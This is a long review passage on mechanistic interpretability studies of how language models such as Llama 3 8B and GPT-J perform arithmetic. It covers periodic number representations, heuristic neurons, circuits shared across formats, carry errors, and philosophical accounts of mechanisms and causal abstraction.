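We would expect the stray 114 from circles with periods up to 100, because 14 and 114 are the same point on them. Feucht and colleagues suggest that sums of months are always small, so the model never has to represent the hundreds in such questions.

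The combining step happens at the last position, in the MLP of layer 18. Only 28 of its 14,336 neurons have value vectors that lie largely in the directions for the answer to a sum, with the cutoff set by eye. These neurons form separate groups whose activations repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 as the sum increases, and each group adds its output to the circle with the same period. All but one of the neurons that met the cutoff for months, weekdays or hours were among the same 28.

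The table shows accuracy after two kinds of zero ablation in layer 18. For the cyclic questions, it covers steps of up to one full cycle.

| Task | Full model | Without the 28 neurons | With only the 28 neurons in that layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, numbers from 1 to 100 | 95% | 24% | 86% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% |

The 28 neurons have a large effect for such a small group, but all the other layers stayed intact, so the last column doesn't show that these neurons can add by themselves. Most of the extra errors in addition occurred when both numbers were large, and the researchers think the cutoff excluded some neurons with long periods. The table also simplifies the results for weekdays. In some experiments, Llama seems to count Monday as 5 rather than 1, and nobody knows why.

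The neurons in each group produce the right angle together. For "four hours after 18:00", each active neuron adds an arrow on its group's circle, and the arrows in a group add up to one that points roughly at the angle for 22. For the four groups, those angles are 0, 144, 72 and 36 degrees, as calculated above for 18 + 4.

The gate and up weights most clearly respond to separate numbers in the questions about hours. For instance, the gate reading of neuron 8887 is high when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and its up reading is high when the number of hours to add leaves remainder 1 after division by 5. About 17 of the 28 neurons split the two numbers like this. But for plain sums of the form $a+b$, both sets of weights respond to both numbers in all 28 neurons. Just before this layer, the two numbers were also much harder to separate in plain sums than in the other tasks. So the simplest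 version of the product, with one number in each factor, fits the questions about hours better than it fits plain sums.

Two neurons have period 2. One activates when one number is even and the other odd, which makes the sum odd, and the other activates when both numbers are even. When Feucht and colleagues zeroed just these two neurons on questions about months, probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours with the wrong parity. Six neurons have period 5, fewer than the eight needed to apply the identities term by term. Other arrangements can use fewer neurons, such as three products with evenly spaced phases, so we can't tell from the count alone how the group works.

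Changing the angles directly also changed the answers. The researchers moved the vector in layer 18 to the angles of another number, and on average the model then gave the answer for that number. But they had to make the circles ten times as large as normal, and the change had little effect on some prompts, such as "three months after January". Other parts of the model must still influence the answer.

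### When models develop these circles

Several of these studies begin with peaks in a Fourier spectrum. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, show that we can conclude very little from such peaks alone. They found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, in word vectors that predate transformers, and even in a count of how often each number occurs in text. Round numbers are more common than others, and this alone produces a pattern that repeats every ten numbers.

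A peak only means that the average vector differs from one last digit to another. Suppose a model placed numbers on a line, moving them 1 unit for each step in the last digit and 3.7 units for each ten. The averages for the ten last digits would differ, producing a peak at period 10. But 14 would be at 7.7, next to 8 at 8.0, and no single cutoff on the line could separate the numbers ending in 4 from those ending in 8.

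Fu and colleagues therefore trained linear probes to classify numbers by remainder, with a score of 0 for chance and 100 for perfect. They tested models with about 300 million weights, each trained on 10 billion tokens of educational web text:

| Model or training text | Score for remainders after division by 10 |
|---|---|
| Transformer, normal text | 85 |
| Transformer, only one number visible at a time | 45 |
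| Transformer, numbers swapped between texts | 29 |
| Transformer, every number replaced by a random draw | About 0 |
| LSTM (an older type of network), normal text | About 0 |

All five had the peaks. The usable circles therefore come from the words and other numbers that appear around each number. Even with normal text, the probes stayed near chance for remainders after division by 3, 7 and 9.

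Training on sums can also produce the circles, depending on how the numbers are split into tokens. In sums of numbers with up to nine digits, each token of the answer holds three digits, so the model must compute each three-digit block and drop anything that carries over into the next. This is addition modulo 1,000, and the circles for 2, 5 and 10 appeared every time. When every number and answer fitted in one token, the sums never wrapped around, and the results varied with the training method and the random starting point. So Llama probably didn't get its circles from one-token sums, the kind used in most neuron studies.

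Zhou and colleagues had seen the practical effect of this in 2024. When they trained GPT-2-small from scratch on one-token sums, it reached only 54% accuracy, but it reached 100% when they gave it the pre-trained model's number vectors and kept them fixed during training.

Peaks at 2, 5 and 10 in a model's number vectors are therefore not enough to show that it adds by angles. This doesn't undermine the patching results of Kantamneni and Tegmark or the ablations of Feucht and colleagues, which don't depend on peaks alone.

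### One neuron, two descriptions

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides earlier research into work that finds algorithms in arithmetic and work that finds heuristics. For single neurons, the two descriptions often coincide. For example, a neuron for results ending in 6 can be described as a heuristic that detects the last digit or as a cosine wave of period 10 that peaks at 6. The labelling algorithm of Nikankin and colleagues would give both versions a perfect match, because in both the strongest activations are exactly those for results ending in 6.

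Other types of periodic neuron can be described as heuristics just as easily. A neuron that follows a wave of period 2 can be labelled as detecting even results, and one that follows part of a slow wave can be labelled as detecting a range. Neuron 8887, which combines a multiple of five with a remainder of 1, would show evenly spaced dots on a grid, as would a heuristic about the last digits of both numbers. It contains a small rule (0 and 1 give 1) and can at the same time supply one term of a trigonometric sum.

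In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one for the rough size of a sum and one for its last digit. These paths also fit both descriptions. We can call them a range heuristic and a digit heuristic, or a slow wave and a fast one.

Even the digit groups of Baeumel and colleagues are similar to periodic representations. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that decimal digits are a kind of helix, with periods of 10, 100 and so on.

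Much of the dispute is therefore about levels of description, since waves describe the vectors that many neurons share and heuristics describe what each neuron responds to. A model could also use both methods. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that compact general circuits and shallow heuristics coexist in the same model. Kantamneni and Tegmark also allow for this, because the helix of the sum had less effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in GPT-J, and some of the Llama neurons that Nikankin and colleagues plotted look unlike any that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in GPT-J. They suspect that Llama's gated MLP layers explain these differences.

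### Where the predictions differ

The two accounts disagree if we read them strictly, since one has neurons that detect clear-cut patterns and the other has a few waves of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100.

A detector for results ending in 6 should respond no more strongly to results ending in 5 or 7 than to those ending in 1. A wave of period 10 that peaks at 6 still has 81% of its peak height at 5 and 7, and is lowest at 1. The circular pattern in Du and colleagues' digit changes favours waves over detectors, at least for the last digit. Neuron 10436 is a counterexample, because it supports the neighbouring digits 6 and 7 with activations of opposite sign, whereas the highest and lowest points of a wave of period 10 are five digits apart. Adding waves with other periods could explain this neuron, but waves with periods of 10, 5, 10/3, 2.5 and 2 can together reproduce any pattern over the ten digits,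 so the wave account would no longer rule anything out.

Remainders after division by 3, 7 or 9 are a cleaner test of the two accounts. A bag of heuristics can include them, and Nikankin and colleagues have them in their list of labels. Circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 don't encode them. For addition, the evidence favours the circles, because Arora and colleagues found no neurons that reliably track these remainders, and Fu and colleagues could barely read them from number vectors. The neuron for multiples of 13 in multiplication doesn't fit the circles, but the helix also did poorly on multiplication.

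Periodic representations explain range neurons less well. A wave of period 100 that peaks between 150 and 180 should also peak between 50 and 80 and between 250 and 280. Neuron 12439 has just one band, so explaining it requires a longer period, the helix's linear component or a real range detector. The main helix experiments can't distinguish these explanations because they used numbers below 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark saw a sharp break in GPT-J's number vectors at 100 and suspect that the model represents three-digit numbers differently, so their evidence doesn't extend to 226 - 68.

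The accounts also differ on which sums a model should get wrong. If a model adds angles, every pair of numbers goes through the same process, and errors should depend on how accurate the waves are. *Close enough?* (2026) cites evidence that arithmetic accuracy can indeed be predicted from how closely the representation of the answer follows sine waves. If a model uses a bag of rules, errors could also cluster on pairs to which few rules, or only weak ones, apply.

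The size of errors could provide a sharper test. With equal weights for periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, the strongest competitors of 22 are 12 and 32. This is consistent with GPT-J's mistakes. When it answers a sum with a wrong number, that number is 10 too low in 46% of cases and 10 too high in 28%. Llama 3.1 8B also has circles of period 20 and 50, and 12 and 32 are opposite 22 on the period-20 circle. With equal weights for all six periods, 2 and 42 become stronger competitors than 12 and 32. If Llama adds with these circles, errors of 20 should be more common relative to errors of 10 than they are in GPT-J. The bag of heuristics gives no particular reason to expect that.

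## Word problems, code and longer numbers

Most of the evidence for heuristics and for waves comes from prompts like "226 - 68 =". The same subtraction can appear in a word problem about apples or in a line of Python, and many sums involve numbers too long for one token. If a model used a separate mechanism for each case, an explanation of how it solves "226 - 68 =" would cover only a small part of its arithmetic.

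### Three senses of "the same circuit"

Two problems can use the same circuit in at least three senses. The same neurons may matter for both, those neurons may have the same activations, or they may do the same job.

The overlap between two lists of important neurons doesn't always show whether the model uses the same method. For example, neuron 10436 would be on the list both for sums ending in 7 and for sums ending in 6, although its activation has opposite signs in the two cases. Two neurons can also do the same job in different formats, so the lists would differ even though the method was the same.

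### Digits, code and words

Naganna and colleagues compared digits, Python code and word problems in Llama 3 8B and two smaller relatives. The format makes a large difference to accuracy, as the results for 2,520 multiplication problems show:

| Model | Digits | Python code | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 21% | 73% | 48% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65% | 90% | 49% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75% | 97% | 65% |

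The smallest model can evidently do many multiplications that it gets wrong when the prompt uses plain digits. Either it uses different neurons for those prompts, or the same neurons have the wrong activations.

For each operator and format, Naganna and colleagues took 200 problems that the model solves. They used 100 to rank the neurons in the second half of the network and kept the rest for testing. They count neurons as shared if they rank near the top for all three formats. The overlap between the formats' top-ranked neurons (intersection over union) is highest when 50 to 100 neurons per layer are included for each format, and falls when more are added. They conclude that all formats use the same small core of neurons, while lower-ranked neurons are more specific to one format.

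The core is unlikely to be due to chance, because three random lists of 100 neurons from a layer of 14,336 would almost never have a neuron in common. The fall in overlap after the peak is harder to interpret. Small effects are difficult to rank from 100 prompts, so noise alone could make the lower parts of the lists disagree. The overlap must also rise again eventually, since lists of every neuron would be identical.

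The shared neurons were enough to keep faithfulness high in the keep-only test. In the knockout test, ablating only these neurons made faithfulness fall quickly, while ablating random sets of the same size had little effect. So the three formats share important neurons in the late MLP layers. But the attention heads and early layers, which the keep-only test leaves intact, have to turn a story or a line of code into two numbers and an operation. Naganna and colleagues note that the sparse attention pattern Mamidanna and colleagues found for plain sums fails on word problems and code.

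*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) compared 13 models and found less sharing between digits and words. Median accuracy was 87% for sums written in digits, but 36% in English, 18% in Spanish and 7% in Italian. On average, about a quarter of the most important 1% of units for digits were also among the most important 1% for English, compared with about 13% for Italian. Models with more overlap between digits and English were also more accurate in English (a correlation of 0.75). This is suggestive at best, because there were only 13 models and a generally better model might have both more overlap and higher accuracy.

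### Repairing a failed run

Naganna and colleagues copied the shared neurons' activations from a successful run in one format into a failed run in another, for up to 600 problems per operator and direction. This repaired over 97% of failures in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% in multiplication. For division, copying from word problems repaired about 90%, while copying from code gave less consistent results. Copying activations from the same number of random neurons repaired almost nothing. The researchers infer that failures in one format come from wrong activations in a shared circuit, rather than from a different circuit.

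That inference is too strong, because most of the copied layers come after layer 19, where the answer can already be decoded with probes in the successful run. The failed run might have misread the operation, received a wrong number or miscalculated. In each case, copying the late neurons would repair the output by bringing over the finished answer.

The result shows that a fairly small set of neurons carries enough of the answer to produce it in another format. This is partly to be expected, because a neuron's value vector is the same in every prompt. An activation that directly raises the logit of "158" in a code prompt will also raise it in a prompt written in digits, apart from the rescaling before the output.

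Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, show how much the layer matters in this kind of test. They took a word problem that amounts to 5 + 3 and patched its activations at the last position into one that amounts to 11 - 7, one layer of Llama 3 8B at a time:

| Layer of the patch | Answer that the patch favours | What the patch carries over |
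|---|---|---|
| 13 to 14 | 18 (11 + 7) | The operation |
| 15 to 16 | Increasingly 8 | The operation and the numbers |
| 18 | 8 (5 + 3) | Everything needed for the answer |

The patch at layer 14 is better evidence for shared machinery than a repair at layer 18 or later would be, because the model has to apply the operation from the other problem to its own numbers. This worked even when the other problem contained letters instead of numbers. Patching from a problem with the answer x - y into one that amounts to 5 + 3 shifted the model's answer towards 2. So Llama 3 8B seems to represent "subtract" in a form that doesn't depend on the wording.

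A control with mismatched numbers could rule out the possibility that the shared neurons repair answers only by giving the model a general push towards doing arithmetic. In this control, the researchers copy activations from a donor run on a different problem, say 300 - 45, into a failed run of 226 - 68. The mismatched donor should also repair the answer if the neurons only give a general push, but not if they carry information about the particular problem. Naganna and colleagues describe this control, but their discussion of the results covers only matched donors and random neurons.

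Even a clear result from the control wouldn't show where the failed run went wrong. If the model gave the donor's answer, 255, the neurons would be specific to the problem, but they could still be carrying an answer that had already been computed. To locate the mistake, we would have to copy activations from earlier layers only and find the first layer where this corrects the answer.

### Whether the shared neurons keep their function

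On average, only 30.6% of the shared neurons kept exactly the same families of labels in all three formats, but the average similarity between two formats was 0.75. A neuron can have several families, so its labels can be similar across formats without matching exactly. For example, a neuron with two families in digits and the same two plus a third in code has a similarity of 2/3.

The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B and their chance levels, which the researchers obtained by shuffling the labels among neurons. The similarities come from a second calculation, which gives somewhat lower values than the first.

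| Operator | Shared neurons | Labelled | Exact match (chance) | Similarity (chance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 784 | 594 | 54% (5%) | 0.70 (0.32) |
| Subtraction | 803 | 761 | 24% (1%) | 0.71 (0.41) |
| Multiplication | 733 | 733 | 20% (2%) | 0.76 (0.57) |
| Division | 768 | 424 | 25% (2%) | 0.49 (0.18) |

(The researchers' tally by family lists 808 cases of digit patterns in the result for addition, more than the 784 shared neurons, so it must count individual labels or come from a larger set.)

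The agreement is clearly above chance, though for multiplication chance alone would produce more than half of the similarity. But a match between families is weak evidence that a neuron has the same function in both formats. The "result range" family includes both neurons for results from 150 to 180 and neurons for results from 700 to 710, so a neuron could switch between these ranges and still count as consistent. For patterns in the result, the labelling method also uses the static score of the right answer, which is the same in every format and so pushes the labels towards agreement regardless of the activations. Comparing the raw activation grids in two formats, square by square, would be a more direct test.

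### Units, tens and hundreds

Baeumel and colleagues compared problems that share part of a calculation. For example, 347 + 231 and 157 + 431 have different answers, but both require 7 + 1 in the units column. If a model works digit by digit, some neurons should respond only to the shared column.

The researchers generated 1,000 additions and 1,000 subtractions of three-digit numbers, all without carrying or borrowing. For each column, they selected the neurons whose activations best separated the possible digit pairs. In Llama 3 8B, the neurons selected for the units column had more similar activations when two sums had the same pair of units digits. In layer 24, the average cosine similarity (1 means the same direction) was 0.58 for these sums, compared with 0.34 for random pairs of sums.

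Swapping one group's activations between 200 pairs of problems gave exactly the intended answer at these rates:

| Model | Operation | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Addition | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | Subtraction | 49% | 19.5% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | Addition | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | Subtraction | 20.5% | 7.5% | 10.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Addition | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |
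| OLMo 2 7B | Subtraction | 64% | 53% | 54.5% |

These figures use the selection threshold that worked best for each group. The intended answer nearly always gained more probability than any other mixture of the two answers' digits, so the groups are partly specific to a column. But they aren't as independent as Baeumel and colleagues suggest. When they swapped the units group in Llama 3 8B additions, the original answer lost 79 percentage points of probability. The intended answer gained 31, and the other mixtures gained 18 in total. The remaining 30 points went to answers with at least one digit from neither sum, which a clean one-column swap shouldn't produce.

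The low rates in Llama 3 70B also limit the claim that these circuits exist regardless of model size. The larger model may have more backup neurons outside the selected groups, or it may depend less on separate columns.

### Stages across the layers

*Addition in Four Movements* divides addition in Llama 3 8B Instruct into four stages. It trains a linear probe for each layer at the last position, and uses the logit lens for the final stage:

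1. The structure of the formula is readable by about layer 14. A probe that learned to distinguish a + b, b + a and a + a on two-digit numbers also worked on four-digit numbers.
2. Carries become readable from layer 14, with nearly perfect accuracy by layer 19. The sum follows a similar course, with a sharp rise around layer 16.
3. The separate digits of the answer are reliably readable only from about layer 28.
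4. The right answer first becomes the logit lens's top token somewhere between layers 23 and 31, most often at layer 30.

This order looks like a procedure, but some of it could result from how the probes were set up. The probes for the sum used groups of ten neighbouring sums, such as 500 to 509. Only the last digit varies within a group, so a probe that picks the right sum by layer 19 must be able to distinguish the last digit by then. It would be odd if the model only represented that digit properly nine layers later. The digit probes may have succeeded later because they had fewer examples, with 1,000 in total compared with 400 for each sum in the other test.

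The carry probes could succeed even if the model never computes a carry. If the vector at the last position encodes the two units digits linearly, a linear classifier can add them itself and check whether the total reaches 10. The probes' accuracy starts to rise around the layers where attention brings the two numbers to the last position, so the probes may be detecting the arrival of the numbers. The paper describes its evidence as correlational.

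### Methods that change with length

Column addition uses the same steps for four-digit and eight-digit numbers. Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024), in *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, asked whether Gemma 2 2B, a small model with single-digit tokens, also uses the same method for numbers of different lengths. They divided additions into 64 tasks, from one digit plus one digit to eight digits plus eight, and used patching to measure how much of the right answer each attention head could restore in each task.

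The locations of the important heads followed roughly three patterns. When both numbers had the same length, most were in layers 14 to 17. When one number had a single digit, they peaked in the early layers and again in the late layers. In the other tasks, they were spread across the network. The researchers call the changes between these patterns "algorithmic phase transitions".

The experiment shows a change in attention, which isn't necessarily a change in algorithm. Sun and colleagues left out the MLP layers because they assumed these mainly retrieve facts, but other studies find that late MLP layers do much of the arithmetic. With single-digit tokens, even strict column addition would need different attention patterns for numbers of different lengths. In 1234 + 5678, each digit is the same distance from its partner, but in 123456 + 789 the model has to line up a short number with the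 end of a long one.

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, repeated the comparison with a graded measure that includes the MLP layers. It ranks about 79,000 connections in the same model by importance for each task, then correlates the rankings. If tasks whose rankings correlate at 0.6 or more count as using the same circuit, there are about five families of tasks. With a threshold of 0.4 there is only one family, and with a threshold close to 1 every task is its own family. The number of "algorithms" therefore depends heavily on the threshold. Noise would keep the correlation below 1 even for two rankings of the same task made from different prompts, so it would help to know how high that correlation is.

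Gemma 2 2B is more accurate when the longer number comes first, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points. This gap doesn't depend on any threshold, and it shows that the model doesn't treat a + b and b + a alike.

### Carries when the first digit comes first

A model with single-digit tokens has to write the most significant digit first, although carries move from right to left. In 147 + 255 = 402, the tens column gives 4 + 5 = 9, so whether the answer starts with 3 or 4 depends on the carry from 7 + 5.

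*The Lookahead Limitation* proposes that models predict a carry from the next column alone. They predict no carry if that column adds up to 8 or less, and a carry if it adds up to 10 or more. A sum of 9 doesn't determine the carry on its own, so the prediction is a guess. As the paper predicted, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B were much less reliable on the first digit when the next column added up to 9, but did well otherwise.

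The overall accuracy fits less well than the paper suggests. The paper predicts 97.4% for the first digit by treating the 19 possible column sums as equally likely. But ten of the 100 pairs of digits add up to 9, so the model should guess about 10% of the time and get about 95% of first digits right. Gemma reached 97.1% without a solved example in the prompt and 98.0% with one. It must therefore get at least 70% of the uncertain cases right, which suggests that it uses some information from digits further along.

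Baeumel and colleagues found a similar pattern in the neuron groups of Gemma 2 9B. While the model produced the first of three digits, 70% to 90% of the neurons in each layer distinguished digit pairs in the hundreds column. The tens group was large only in layers 28 to 31, and there was no units group. The tens group may compute whether there will be a carry, but the researchers didn't test this with an intervention.

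With three-digit tokens, the carry problem moves to the boundaries between tokens. Llama 3 writes the answer to 111,382 + 111,634 as "223" and then "016". To get the final 3 in "223", it has to account for a carry that starts in the tens column (8 + 3) and passes through the hundreds column, where 3 + 6 = 9. Accuracy on that digit dropped sharply in such cases, but not when the carry started in the hundreds column.

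### What small models can learn

Writing left to right doesn't alone cause this weakness. In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained 46 small transformers with two to four layers on numbers of 5 to 15 digits, using extra examples with long chains of carries. Most of the addition models got fewer than ten questions in a million wrong.

From these models, the researchers derived an exact method. It first gives each column $n$ a verdict $T_n$ based on its two digits alone: 0 for no carry (a total of 8 or less), 1 for a carry (10 or more) and U for uncertain (exactly 9). The units column receives no carry, so a total of 9 there counts as 0. The method then combines a column's verdict with that of the columns to its right:

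$$\text{combine}(X, Y) = \begin{cases} Y & \text{if } X = \text{U} \\ X & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For 147 + 255, the tens column is U because its digits sum to 9, so it carries only if the units column does. The units column is 1 because its digits sum to 12, which produces a carry. The combined result is therefore 1, and the answer starts with 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. The same step can be repeated for a longer run of columns that sum to 9, but a method that looks only one column ahead can't tell whether a U column will carry.

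Ablation supports this account. Quirke and colleagues linked 48 of a five-digit model's 152 components to the method, where a component is an attention head or MLP at a particular position. When they kept those 48 and mean-ablated the rest, the model retained 94% of its normal accuracy. Keeping 48 random components instead preserved none of it. With the linked components kept, a harsher ablation that replaced the other activations with values from different sums preserved 62%.

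The training data may explain much of the difference from large models. With random digits, three given adjacent columns each add up to 9 in only one sum in a thousand, so a short lookahead rarely causes errors on ordinary training text. Evidence that large pretrained models use a similar procedure is still thin. Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, found that small models add the digits in one layer and handle carries in the next, but reports only suggestive evidence of this in three models with 7 billion weights each.

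### Long sums in larger models

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested leading models from 2025 on adding two numbers of up to 100 digits, asking for just the answer. Accuracy fell with length in every model that didn't run code. Two kinds of mistake accounted for 88% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 63% of GPT-5's and 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

In the first kind of error, the model misaligns the numbers. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which seem to use three-digit tokens, were most often off by three places, while the Gemini models, which use single-digit tokens, were usually off by one. GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which left no shorter token at the end.

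The second kind of error is carrying when a column adds up to 9, or failing to carry when it adds up to 10, counting any carry into the column. About a fifth of columns add up to 9 or 10. In several models, these errors looked roughly independent, so a sum with $n$ such columns comes out right with probability $(1-p)^n$, where $p$ is the chance of an error in each one. If $p$ is 1%, a 75-digit sum with 15 of these columns would be right 86% of the time.

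These tests don't look inside the models, but the same errors could help distinguish two explanations of carry mistakes. A column can reach 10 as 9 plus an incoming carry, or as 5 + 5 with no carry. If the model looks ahead only one column, it has trouble only with the first case. Wen and colleagues describe the carry as a continuous signal that the model rounds. If they are right, 5 + 5 followed by small digits should also be error-prone, because it lies just above the threshold. Bie and colleagues count both cases together, so counting them separately would be a simple test of the two explanations.

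## When a circuit of neurons counts as a mechanism

A few thousand neurons provide most of the information Llama 3 8B uses to choose between possible answers to a short arithmetic problem, and most of them match simple number patterns. Whether this explains how the model gets from 226 - 68 to 158 depends partly on what we expect from an explanation. Philosophers of science have studied that question using examples from biology, and computer scientists have turned it into a test they can run on a network.

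### Parts, activities and arrows

*Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to an end condition. For example, one nerve cell signals to another by releasing molecules, which cross a gap, bind to receptors on the second cell and change its voltage. The cells, molecules and receptors are entities, and releasing, crossing and binding are activities. Machamer and colleagues discuss only neurobiology and molecular biology, and leave open whether their analysis fits other fields.

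The definition of a mechanism fits a language model fairly well. The entities are attention heads and neurons, and the activities include copying a number to the last position and adding a value vector to the residual stream. The process starts with four tokens and ends with a logit for each possible answer.

If we draw a mechanism as A → B → C, the letters stand for entities and the arrows for activities. Machamer and colleagues count an arrow that nobody can explain as a gap in the explanation. They point out that pneumonia disappears because of what penicillin does, not because of penicillin as such. A list of 3,200 neurons is a list of entities, and even with a label for each neuron, it leaves out most of the activities.

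Organisation also matters to whether a circuit counts as a mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) contrasts mechanisms with aggregates, whose properties are simple sums of the properties of their parts. The bag of heuristics resembles an aggregate in this respect, because the logit of "158" is a simple sum of the neurons' contributions. If the bag is a mechanism, much of its organisation must be in how the neurons get their activations, and the experiments on heuristic neurons provide the least evidence about how that happens.

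### Matching a network to an algorithm

In a definition quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Woodward requires a model of a mechanism to describe each part by a rule that still holds when we intervene. He also requires that we can change one part's rule without changing the others, and that the model shows how the output would vary if we changed the inputs or the parts.

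Causal abstraction formalizes a similar idea. We write a simple algorithm with intermediate variables and claim that certain parts of the network hold those variables. The claim is correct if changing one of those parts affects the network's answer in the same way that changing the matching variable affects the algorithm's answer.

Suppose the algorithm works out how many tens the result contains, $T$, and its units digit, $U$, and then outputs $10T + U$. For 226 - 68 = 158, $T$ is 15 and $U$ is 8. For 347 - 125 = 222, $T$ is 22 and $U$ is 2. If we replace only $U$ in the first problem with its value from the second, the algorithm outputs 152. We then copy the activations that supposedly hold $U$ from the network's run on the second problem into its run on the first, and check whether it also answers 152. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network gives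 the algorithm's answer. Baeumel and colleagues swap digit groups in this way.

A variable need not correspond to particular neurons. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, describe the general case with an alignment map $\phi$, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activations $h$ as an equally long list of new variables. A block of this list stands for $U$, and the swap is

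$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h) \text{ with the block for } U \text{ taken from } \phi(h_{\text{other}})\big)$$

The blocks are groups of neurons if $\phi$ changes nothing, and sets of directions if $\phi$ is a rotation. $\phi$ can also be a neural network, and then a block can be almost any function of the activations.

### Where, what and how

Papers on circuits often support three different claims with the same experiments. For 226 - 68, they might look like this:

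| Claim | Example | Relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Where the computation happens | The answer depends on 200 neurons in layer 24 | Patching and ablation |
| What each part responds to | Neuron 12439 activates when the result is between 150 and 180 | Activation grids and labels |
| How the parts produce the output | Earlier layers supply the size of the two numbers, neuron 12439 turns it into a range, and that range helps put 158 ahead of 258 | Path patching, swaps with a predicted result, replacing neurons with their descriptions |

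The usual argument follows the rows of the table in order and has three steps, each of which can fail. The first is that ablating these neurons ruins the answer, so the computation happens in them. The second is that they activate on number patterns, so they detect those patterns. The third is that the patterns together would single out 158, so this is how the model finds it.

### What a missing part shows

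Ablation shows what a network does without a part, which may differ from what the part does in the intact network. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured this difference in *The Hydra Effect*, using a model with 7 billion weights and 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced one layer's output at the last position with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer contributed directly to the logit of the model's preferred token.

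When researchers ablated an attention layer in the middle of the network, changes in later layers made up for about 70% of the loss. Some of the compensation came from a later attention layer that contributed more than usual. The rest came from late MLP layers, which normally lower the preferred token's score but lowered it less when the score was already reduced. Some researchers had suspected that models learn to compensate in this way because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network, but this model was trained without dropout.

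McGrath and colleagues still see a use for ablation. Compensation is usually incomplete, so removing an important part has some effect. Comparing that effect with the part's direct contribution shows how much the rest of the network compensated.

Compensation also doesn't mean that there is no mechanism, because the later layers still follow the same rule. It does mean that we can't conclude a component did little just because removing it changed little.

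Yan found that Llama 3 8B hardly needs attention from layer 18 onwards to compute sums. Researchers could therefore switch off attention in those layers before ablating late neurons, so that attention couldn't compensate for the loss. Any remaining compensation would have to come from later MLP layers.

The late MLP layers in this study also contain neurons that may be hard to label. McGrath and colleagues note that a neuron that responds to the model's emerging answer may have no clear meaning in terms of the prompt. Some of the unlabeled arithmetic neurons could be of this kind. For example, a neuron that suppresses whichever number the model currently favors would respond to how far that number leads the others, and its activation grid might look like noise.

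### Finding a fact and editing it

Researchers often confirm that they have found the part of a model responsible for a behaviour by changing that part and checking that the behaviour changes as expected. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this reasoning on 652 facts that GPT-J outputs correctly, such as the country a university is in.

To locate each fact, they added random noise to the subject of the sentence, restored the original output of a few neighbouring MLP layers, and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered. They then used ROME to rewrite the fact at various layers. If facts are easiest to change where they are stored, edits should work best at layers where restoring the original output had a large effect.

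They found almost no such relationship. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the localisation results raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual place for these edits, the correlation was slightly negative (-0.13).

Part of this may be a ceiling effect. ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so localisation had little left to explain. But they also tried four variants of the editing task, including erasing facts and strengthening them, and used three more editing methods. The choice of layer then explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, leaving more for localisation to explain, yet localisation still never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

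The researchers don't think this makes localisation wrong. In their view, localisation shows where a representation carries the information, while editing shows where an intervention can change the output. Since every layer adds to the same residual stream, an edit in one layer can override what several others contribute.

By the same reasoning, steering a digit by setting certain neurons is not independent confirmation that the model normally computes the digit there.

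### Eighty-five circuits in one small network

More than one explanation may pass the same tests perfectly. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

The researchers first looked for circuits and then interpreted them, as Nikankin and colleagues did. They found 85 circuits, each a different part of the network that computes XOR perfectly on its own. For each circuit, they then listed every consistent way to interpret its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR. The circuits had an average of 536 interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

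They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for a place where the network implements it. (The search for the Clock algorithm in GPT-J is closer to this approach.) They tried two algorithms that build XOR from simpler gates and found 159 placements with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and every network had more than one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

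It isn't clear how much of this carries over to addition in Llama. XOR has only four input combinations, so many small networks can reproduce it, whereas a circuit for addition has to fit tens of thousands of pairs and hundreds of answers. But Llama also has many more neurons from which alternative circuits could be built. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are toys, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why. They also found 3,209 circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that classifies handwritten digits as zeros or ones.

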